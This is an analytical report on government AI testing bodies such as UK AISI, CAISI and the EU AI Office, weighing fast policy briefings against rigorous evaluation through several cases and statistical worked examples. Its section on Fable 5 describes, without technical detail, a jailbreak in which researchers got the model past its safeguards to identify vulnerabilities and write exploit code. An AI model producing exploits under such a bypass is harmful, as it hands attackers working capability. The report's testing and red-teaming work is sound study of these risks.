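# Serving Policymakers and Advancing Evaluation Science in Public AI Testing Bodies

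## The two jobs of a public AI testing body

A public AI testing body is an organisation that a government runs or funds to test advanced AI models and tell officials what the results mean. Britain and the United States announced the first two, each called an "AI safety institute", in November 2023, around the British-hosted AI Safety Summit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

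A public AI testing body has two jobs. The first is to serve policymakers, such as a minister or security official who wants to know, usually soon, whether a new model could help somebody break into a power company's computers. The second is evaluation science, which is research into how to test AI models so that the results are valid, precise and repeatable. People disagree about whether the demand for quick answers makes the testing less rigorous, and whether each job also improves the other.

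The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British body, gives two reasons for the state to test AI systems. First, in 2023 most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. The second reason, which still separates public testers from private ones, is that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

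### The main bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. That November the government made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and companies share their models with it voluntarily. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and said that its work would not change, but its stated remit changed slightly. The founding paper included biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test. Ministers ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech in the UK government's announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and emphasised weapons, cyber-attacks and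 crime.

The American body sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement institute and part of the Department of Commerce. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly because of President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Hendrix (2026) recounts that episode in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. CAISI is the clearer name to keep, since most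 of the centre's work appeared under it.

The other bodies that matter most here are Japan's AI Safety Institute, France's INESIA and the European Commission's AI Office, which also enforces part of the EU's AI Act.

### From access to a briefing

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The UK government said in 2023 that evaluations would have no pass mark, that the institute would not declare any system "safe", and that others would remain responsible for releasing models.

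The steps between getting access to a model and briefing an official are easiest to follow in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from the institute's first year. The details will have changed since then, but any such body has to take roughly the same steps.

Before the testers have the model, they pick the risks, write the tasks, decide how to score them, and draft the report with gaps for the numbers. Reviewers approve all of this in advance. The developer then grants access. Testers ask for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, along with control over the other safeguards and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on tasks they choose. They don't have to negotiate access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run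 them. CAISI has assessed models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. A model that fails a hacking task with a bare prompt may pass once it has a command line and several attempts. Too little elicitation therefore makes a model look weaker than it is. But if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the result will be too high. UK AISI uses separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

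Testing bodies run the fastest tests first. These include question sets, where a second language model grades the answers using rubrics written by experts, and "capture the flag" exercises, where the model has to find a hidden item in a target computer system. Expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help out of the model, is slower. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as web search, are slower still.

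UK AISI planned to arrange these methods in tiers. The light, automated tier takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A worrying result triggers a further one to two weeks of manual work, and a large jump in capability triggers a tier that can last several weeks. The institute called the tiers a work in progress.

The tests produce a score, but an official needs to know what it implies about real-world harm. If a model solves forty percent of the hacking tasks, for example, the official needs to know whether a hospital is in danger. To assess that, the testers need a risk model, an account of who would do the harm, by which steps, and which of those steps the AI makes easier. They also need a baseline, such as the performance of human experts or earlier models, because a score of forty percent is hard to interpret without a comparison. They then check the work,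 tell the developer, and brief the government.

A testing body may brief policymakers on one model or on the whole field. UK AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A prime minister can use such a statement, but it doesn't show how good the underlying tests were.

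### Both jobs in the mandates

The UK government planned from the start for its institute to do both jobs. It gave the institute three functions: running evaluations, driving foundational research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. As part of the research, it promised to develop better tests "in parallel to efforts to rapidly implement existing" ones. Researchers would also study what one can conclude from a test, which the government described as "characterising the claims that can be supported by those evaluations".

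It is optimistic to expect the fast job and the slow job to run "in parallel". They can if they draw on different people, or on the same people in different weeks, but the government set no rule for when both need the same people at once. The institute's mission also adds some pressure to work quickly, because it exists to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. A careful finding that arrives after the surprise does not serve that aim, however good the method.

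The American mandate has the same pairing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties working with defence, energy and intelligence agencies "to develop evaluation methods, as well as conduct evaluations and assessments". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses nearly identical wording, so the pairing remained after the latest renaming.

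The centre's publications show that the two jobs run on different timescales. NIST's news list includes assessments of particular models, a paper on the statistical validity of language-model evaluations, and a draft guide to measuring uplift. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so an assessment of GLM-5.2 had about two months in which it described the company's newest model. The centre is accepting public comments on the draft guide until 22 February 2027.

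### Six properties of a rigorous test

Any testing body will call its work rigorous, so the word is useful only if outsiders can check the claim. Six properties are enough for that check, and outsiders can look for each one in a published assessment.

- Valid tests: the tasks measure the ability that matters for the decision, with enough elicitation to bring it out. This is hard when the real thing is too dangerous to try. Testers then use a harmless stand-in, and they owe the reader evidence that success on the stand-in tracks success on the real task.
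- Stated uncertainty: the assessment gives a margin of error, along with the number of tasks and of repeated runs that produced it.
- Choices fixed in advance: the testers settled the tasks, the scoring and the form of the main claims before they saw any results. Scientists call this preregistration. It stops people from hunting through the data for the most striking comparison.
- Repeatable methods: another team with the same model and the same description would get about the same result.
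- Disclosed limits: the testers write down what they did not test and which conclusions the results cannot carry.
- Outside review: competent people who do not work for the body, and have no stake in the answer, examined the work.

A test result can be timely but too imprecise to show whether a new model is more capable than earlier ones, as in this invented example. A company releases an open-weight model on a Monday, and a minister has to decide by Friday whether to warn hospitals about it. The testers have 20 hacking tasks and run each once. The new model solves 9 (45 percent), and the best earlier open model solved 6 (30 percent). If we treat the tasks as independent draws, the standard error of the difference is √(0.45 × 0.55/20 + 0.30 × 0.70/20), or about 0.15, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −15 to +45 percentage points. The new model might be far better at hacking than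 the earlier one, or somewhat worse.

Suppose another team takes three months, builds 400 tasks, and finds the same 45 and 30 percent. Its interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 22 points, so the new model is better at these tasks. This evidence is stronger than Friday's, but unlike Friday's, it arrives too late. The minister decided long ago, and attackers have had the model for three months.

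The Friday team could still have put the interval in the briefing and noted that each task ran only once. Each addition takes a minute. Choosing the tasks in advance takes longer, but the team can do it before the Monday. The deadline itself rules out running 380 more tasks, patient elicitation and a round of outside review. Whether speed reduces rigor is therefore a separate question for each of these six practices, and I would be surprised if the answer were the same for all of them.

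### Two rival expectations

Scholars of science and policy argued about this kind of problem decades before AI testing bodies existed. Their work supports two expectations about what happens when one organisation does both jobs.

One might expect a trade-off between serving policymakers and advancing evaluation science. Good methods take time, and researchers who are answering a minister's question have less time to check whether their tasks measure anything. Officials also choose the questions, and they may choose ones that tests answer badly. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" among CAISI's focus areas. A government can reasonably want to know about this, but it is much harder to test than whether a given model can find a given software flaw.

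Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described the extreme case in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He argued that some questions look scientific but cannot be answered by science. In his best-known example, about low doses of radiation, an experimenter would need about eight billion mice to show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a dose of 150 millirem raises their mutation rate by half a percent. The question "Could this model contribute to a catastrophe?" is somewhat similar, because the event is rare and nobody can run the experiment. Weinberg thought that scientists in this position owe the public a clear statement of where the science stops. Such a statement is an example of the disclosed limits described above, and it is of little use to an official who wants a yes or a no.

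In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the science advisers of American regulatory agencies, Sheila Jasanoff distinguished research science from regulatory science. Researchers have open-ended timetables and answer mainly to their peers. Regulatory scientists work to legal deadlines and under political pressure, often leave their studies unpublished, and also answer to legislators, courts and the press. Jasanoff did not regard their work as merely bad research. She thought it should aim at "serviceable truth", knowledge that is scientifically acceptable and good enough to support a reasoned decision, without waiting for certainty that may never come. If she is right, a Friday briefing should not be judged by the standards of an academic paper. The six properties still apply to the briefing, but the amount of evidence it needs depends on the decision.

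The other expectation is that the two jobs will support each other. The argument starts with live cases, which give researchers access, since a developer has more reason to open an unreleased model to a government than to a university group. Live cases also provide data, because a body that tests model after model builds up the baselines that a single study lacks. And they raise problems worth studying. For example, one of the open questions that the AI Security Institute named in its first year was how far a quick automated test predicts the result of the slow, expensive one. Answering it requires running both tests on real models to see where the quick one misses. The answer would make the next urgent request easier to meet, since testers would know when the quick test is enough.

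David Cash, William Clark, Frank Alcock and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, report findings that support both sides. They studied efforts to link research with decisions on the environment and development, and judged the information by its salience (whether it bears on the decision at hand), its credibility (whether the evidence is technically sound) and its legitimacy (whether the people it affects regard the process as fair). Attempts to raise one of these usually weakened the others. For instance, a private briefing on Friday is salient, but no outsider has checked it and the developer has had no chance to dispute it. But they also found that the more effective efforts achieved enough of all three, often through organisations that worked between researchers and decision-makers and answered to both, as a public AI testing body is meant to do.

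The two expectations lead to different predictions. If the trade-off dominates, rushed assessments should lack more of the six properties than those given more time, and the body should do less research on methods when requests pile up. If the two jobs support each other, papers on methods should start from problems testers encountered in real assessments, and later assessments should use the improved methods. This last step is the most important to check, because lessons can't improve later assessments if nobody has time to write them up.

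Both predictions can come true at once. A June deadline may spoil one test but teach the testers something that improves every test the following year. When a test lacks a property, the deadline is not necessarily the cause. Testers may withhold a method because it would help an attacker, or run too few tasks because the team is small, and another month would not have changed either.

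## Who sets the questions and the deadlines

In the invented example, the minister chose both the question and the Friday deadline, and the testers had no say in either. How much say real testers have depends mostly on where their government put them and what the law lets them demand. It helps to ask of each body who may request a test, who sets the deadline, who must act on the result, and what protects time for research on methods from urgent requests.

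| Body | Who may request a test | Who sets the date | Who must act on the result | What protects method research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Ministers and the institute, if the developer agrees | Mostly the developer, through its release date | Nobody | A research role in the founding paper, but no law |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department and White House offices, if the developer agrees | The developer or the White House | Nobody | NIST's measurement mission, but no law of its own |
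| EU AI Office | The office itself, sometimes after an alert from independent scientists | The office | The developer, which risks a fine | Little, though the office may hire outside experts |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | The ministries that share in running it, if the developer agrees | Mostly the institute | Nobody | Few urgent tests compete with it |
| France's INESIA | Two government offices that steer it, if the developer agrees | Those offices and the member laboratories | Nobody | Members keep their own staff and budgets |

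### Bodies that depend on consent

UK AISI chooses which risks to test within the remit that ministers set, but it has much less control over when it tests. The developer decides when to grant access, and the findings are most useful before release. Even with early access, testing misses some risks. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once companies and government agencies are using a system, and that evaluation tends to lag behind deployment.

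The institute makes up for its lack of legal power partly through its connections. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes several. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can use its findings directly.

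Wallich and a colleague also developed training on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. This probably helps keep the testing rigorous, because an official who knows what a hacking score measures is less likely to demand a number that the test can't supply. But the prime minister's office also has a short route to the testers for urgent requests, and the founding paper set no rule for them.

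Japan's government put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that also works on cybersecurity, and several ministries help direct it. The institute opened in February 2024 and has focused more on guidance, including guides to safety evaluation and red teaming, than on judging new models. Work on evaluation methods therefore competes with few urgent tests, but the arrangement is less useful to a minister who needs a quick answer about a particular model.

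INESIA, which the French government launched in early 2025, is a federation with no legal identity. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer its four existing member organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the state's digital regulation experts, and LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory. Researchers at LNE and Inria still work for employers whose main business is measurement or research, so a minister cannot easily reassign them to urgent work. But a federation is slower to answer urgent questions because several organisations must agree first. Singapore has protected research differently, by making the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute.

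### The EU AI Office

Of these five bodies, only the EU AI Office has a legal right to test a model whose developer objects. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks).

Article 92 of the Act allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the law, if the company's documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of such a risk with a formal alert. For an evaluation, the Commission may demand access to the model, including its source code, and set the deadline for providing it. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can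 also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is grounds for a fine.

Under these powers, the company has to meet the deadline. The powers should also give officials a selfish reason to care about rigor, because a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Its lawyers will look for tasks that the testers ran only once and for unstated margins of error. The regulatory scientists Jasanoff described worked under the same kind of scrutiny.

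Enforcement powers also have drawbacks. A company that might face a fine has less reason to volunteer an unreleased model or explain where its safeguards fail. Enforcement may also shift research on testing methods toward proving breaches, a narrower aim than finding out what a model can do. The powers are only four months old, so these are expectations about how the office will behave, based on very little experience.

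### CAISI before the summer of 2026

The law requires NIST to do measurement research, but no statute establishes CAISI, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was able to remake it in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

CAISI's access to unreleased models rests on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new agreements cover tests before and after release as well as related research, so in principle they serve both of CAISI's jobs. Transformer reports that in May the department removed the section of its website describing them, without explanation.

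President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, gave another agency a large part in deciding which models need testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, sets a classified standard for models' cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. Developers that take part then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who include operators of critical infrastructure.

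Thirty days is a fairly generous window. If American testers kept to the timings UK AISI planned in its first year, they would have two to sixteen days left after the automated and manual tests for the deepest investigations.

The Federation objects that nobody outside these agencies can catch a mistake in the standard or in its application. In August, the White House announced its framework for evaluating advanced models but did not make it public (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Testers may well have fixed their choices in advance under such a framework, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

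### The decision on Mythos and Fable

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two versions of one Anthropic model. Fable has strong safeguards and is meant for general use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released both on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

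According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this technical finding with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it straight to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. By Friday evening Lutnick had imposed export controls, which are legal limits on giving foreigners access to a technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other companies.

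CAISI seems to have had little influence on this decision. Transformer reports that CAISI staff apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended more on a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders.

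Officials had some technical support. According to We Got This Covered's summary of a Politico report, a senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. If that second-hand account is right, the NSA presumably confirmed that the jailbreak worked. Officials also needed a baseline to tell whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new.

Anthropic later ran the comparison itself and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, so the same comparison from a public body would have been more credible. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities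 in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge.

This case doesn't fit the trade-off between speed and rigor well. A competent team could probably have run the useful test in a few days, because it needed only a handful of existing models and a short list of known vulnerabilities. If the government made a mistake, it was acting before its own testers had answered that question.

CAISI's work continued after the controls were in place, and on the following Monday Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, and found that it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly even of the old safeguards, whose failure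 had led to the controls. But Anthropic supports the phrase with no number or list of attacks, and CAISI published no assessment that readers could use to check it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". It is hard to tell how much the tests contributed, because Bessent and Wiles were also pressing the department to help restore access. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official for export administration, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

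Anthropic responded by promising the government more help with testing: earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government tests and research. That could help with both of CAISI's jobs, but it would also make the testers depend more on a company they test, and the company could withdraw the help at any time.

### The decision on GPT-5.6

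CAISI's tests played a clearer part in the decision on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but White House offices still decided to delay the full release. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the first release to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI explained that the vetting framework required by the June order did not exist yet, Fortune (2026) reported.

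OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It had already done extensive testing, including 700,000 hours of processor time spent attacking its own system. In its tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the most powerful version of the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

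CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials cleared the model in early July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives 9 July as the date for general release, thirteen days after the preview began. Going by UK AISI's early timings, thirteen days would cover the automated tests and perhaps the start of the manual work. It is not public which tests CAISI ran, or whether any result could have delayed the release further.

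Transformer nevertheless calls CAISI's involvement in this decision peripheral too. The two accounts are compatible, because a body can do all of the testing and still have little influence on what officials decide. Transformer also looked at the two companies' documents describing the testing of these models. Both documents list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Companies choose what to include, so this is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work. But it suggests that a British institute with no power over American companies had a more visible effect on their safeguards than the American centre did.

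### Reporting to the White House

Some months earlier, around April 2026, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, adds that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason.

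In an Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former government officials said anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the centre still belonged to the Commerce Department, and the head of NIST was its acting director.

Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could have findings altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

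The events of June give the hopeful reading some support. CAISI's tests had little effect on the Fable decision, partly because the people who made that decision worked elsewhere. Testers who work beside those people may at least be heard before the next decision.

But the critics have a good point about who would be in charge. The offices of Kratsios and Cairncross asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the same two men supervise the testers, they will oversee work that could show such a request to be unnecessary or too weak. An informal reporting line makes this worse because it leaves little record of who asked for what. If somebody softened a finding before it reached decision-makers, outsiders would struggle to trace the change.

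UK AISI and CAISI are both close to political power, and UK AISI's technology chief even advises the prime minister. This closeness is more worrying at CAISI because the centre stopped publishing its assessments of models in June 2026. When a finding is published, outsiders can at least compare it with what officials later say about it.

The move could also affect research on methods. The AP calls CAISI "tiny", and losing three senior people will weaken a centre that small. Those three will presumably spend more of their time on the White House's immediate needs.

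### Proposals in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient but withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million.

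The bill would mainly make the centre more secure. A future secretary could no longer abolish CAISI single-handedly, and researchers might be more willing to start a three-year study there. The bill would do much less about influence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead. They see a conflict of purpose because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome a finding that slows a profitable product. The Department of Energy has national security resources and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. But leaving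 NIST would separate CAISI from the one parent agency whose main work is measurement, which is now the best protection for its research on methods.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private auditors. Developers of the most advanced models would need a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

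This plan could ease the competition between the two jobs. Private firms would do much of the routine testing, and CAISI would have to work out what makes an audit competent, which is largely a question about methods. But the plan would also make CAISI close to a regulator, and granting licences and settling disputes have their own deadlines. If developers choose and pay their auditors, CAISI would have to watch for auditors that win business by being lenient.

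The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats found that provision too broad, so the sponsors began to put parts of the draft forward as separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from developers. It was introduced in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee session on it in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

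Progress then seems to have stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. None of the three bills described here appears to have become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of Defense name certain federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the classified evaluation standards. The executive branch could do this without waiting for Congress. These centres already hold government contracts and have secure facilities. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would provide the outside review that the June order lacks, and government agencies would still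 make the final decision. The Federation accepts that another assessor adds time. If the review of each model has to fit within the existing 30 days, the testers will have fewer days to run their tests.

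## What a short deadline does to a test

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is one of the closest real cases to the minister's Friday deadline. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only on hosted servers, and planned to publish the weights, the model's trained parameters, by 27 July. The assessment came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the planned date for the weights.

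The two institutes reported that Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, but better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of June. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

CAISI had published a much longer report on GLM-5.2 six days earlier, so it is possible to see what the testers left out when they had only a week. (CAISI's June halt on publishing assessments evidently did not extend to Chinese open-weight models, since it published assessments of three of them between July and September.)

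### Seven days with Kimi K3

The testers' first problem was access, because outsiders have to run a model on someone else's servers until the company publishes the weights. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that they ran only a selective set of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not explain further. They may have been unwilling to send secret test tasks to servers they did not control. For GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Waiting for Kimi K3's weights would probably have solved the hosting problem, but officials would have had no warning before the weights came out.

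Next, testers need to check that the model is running properly. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two public question sets. UK AISI and CAISI did not describe a check like this for Kimi K3, though they may have run one and left it out of their short report.

The biggest cut was in the choice of tests. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. It also covers how easily an attacker can hijack the model or get past its safeguards. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on one benchmark, ExploitBench, and one simulated network. UK AISI also has a set of 70 short hacking tasks, such as attacking websites and breaking ciphers, and normally gives a model five attempts at each. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, UK AISI said it planned to test Kimi K3 in the same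 way once the weights were public.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Lee and Brumley object that earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a successful exploit, although most of the difficulty comes after the crash. Their benchmark gives credit for each stage, from reaching the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program.

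Partial credit is especially useful in a small test. Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, and neither did GLM-5.2 when Japan's institute tested it later, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given both models zero. With partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

But all 41 tasks concern one piece of software. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from this benchmark alone, and disclosed that this made the estimate's confidence interval wider than those for other models. The disclosure is good practice, but the wider interval only accounts for luck on the tasks the testers ran. It cannot show how the model would have done at other kinds of hacking.

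By CAISI's figures, two American models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored about the same on ExploitBench (38.1 and 40.7 percent) but far apart on CAISI's set of capture-the-flag exercises (48.4 and 70.5 percent). A tester who had only a week and ran only ExploitBench would have missed that 22-point gap.

The safeguards test was also smaller for Kimi K3 than for GLM-5.2. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and it refused none. Attackers can therefore get help by not stating a malicious purpose, which is more useful to know than only that the safeguards are weak. The Kimi K3 finding covers only exploit development and simulated attacks, so it is not clear whether that model would refuse an openly criminal request.

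Elicitation also takes time, because testers have to learn which prompts and settings suit a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI did no elicitation specific to the open-weight models in its July study, and thought this probably made its results slightly too low. The Kimi K3 testers don't mention any special elicitation either. In a security warning, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because attackers can spend months finding better settings.

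The testers could work so fast largely because they already had the tests and the comparisons. Before Kimi K3 existed, UK AISI had already tested four closed American models that could complete the simulated network. One of them was probably Claude Mythos Preview. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, UK AISI had found by May that a newer version of that model completed the network in six out of ten attempts. In July the testers needed to run only the new model. Using existing tests also limits testers' freedom to design a test around the result they want, although in this case they still chose which tests to run.

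### What ten attempts can show

The simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four groups. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It completed the whole attack once, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

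How much can anyone conclude from one success in ten? The method used earlier for the invented hacking tasks works badly with so few attempts. It gives an interval of 10 percent plus or minus 19 points, which includes negative success rates. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead. For a success rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

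where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.1 and n = 10, the middle of the interval is 0.211 and each side is 0.193 wide. Kimi K3's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. For seven successes the interval runs from about 40 to 89 percent, and for six from about 31 to 83. All this assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

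Ten attempts are enough to support the claim that Kimi K3 can complete the simulated attack at all, since that takes only one genuine success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if somebody gives it initial access to the network. Whether that conclusion is right depends less on the number of attempts than on how closely the simulation resembles a real company. The testers listed the differences: nobody defends the simulated network, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the goal.

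The claim that Kimi K3 is worse than the leading models is also fairly well supported. If Kimi K3 and the model with seven successes were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by luck about 2 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. For the model with six successes, the figure is about 6 percent, which is weaker evidence. But the other results also support the claim. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, those models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

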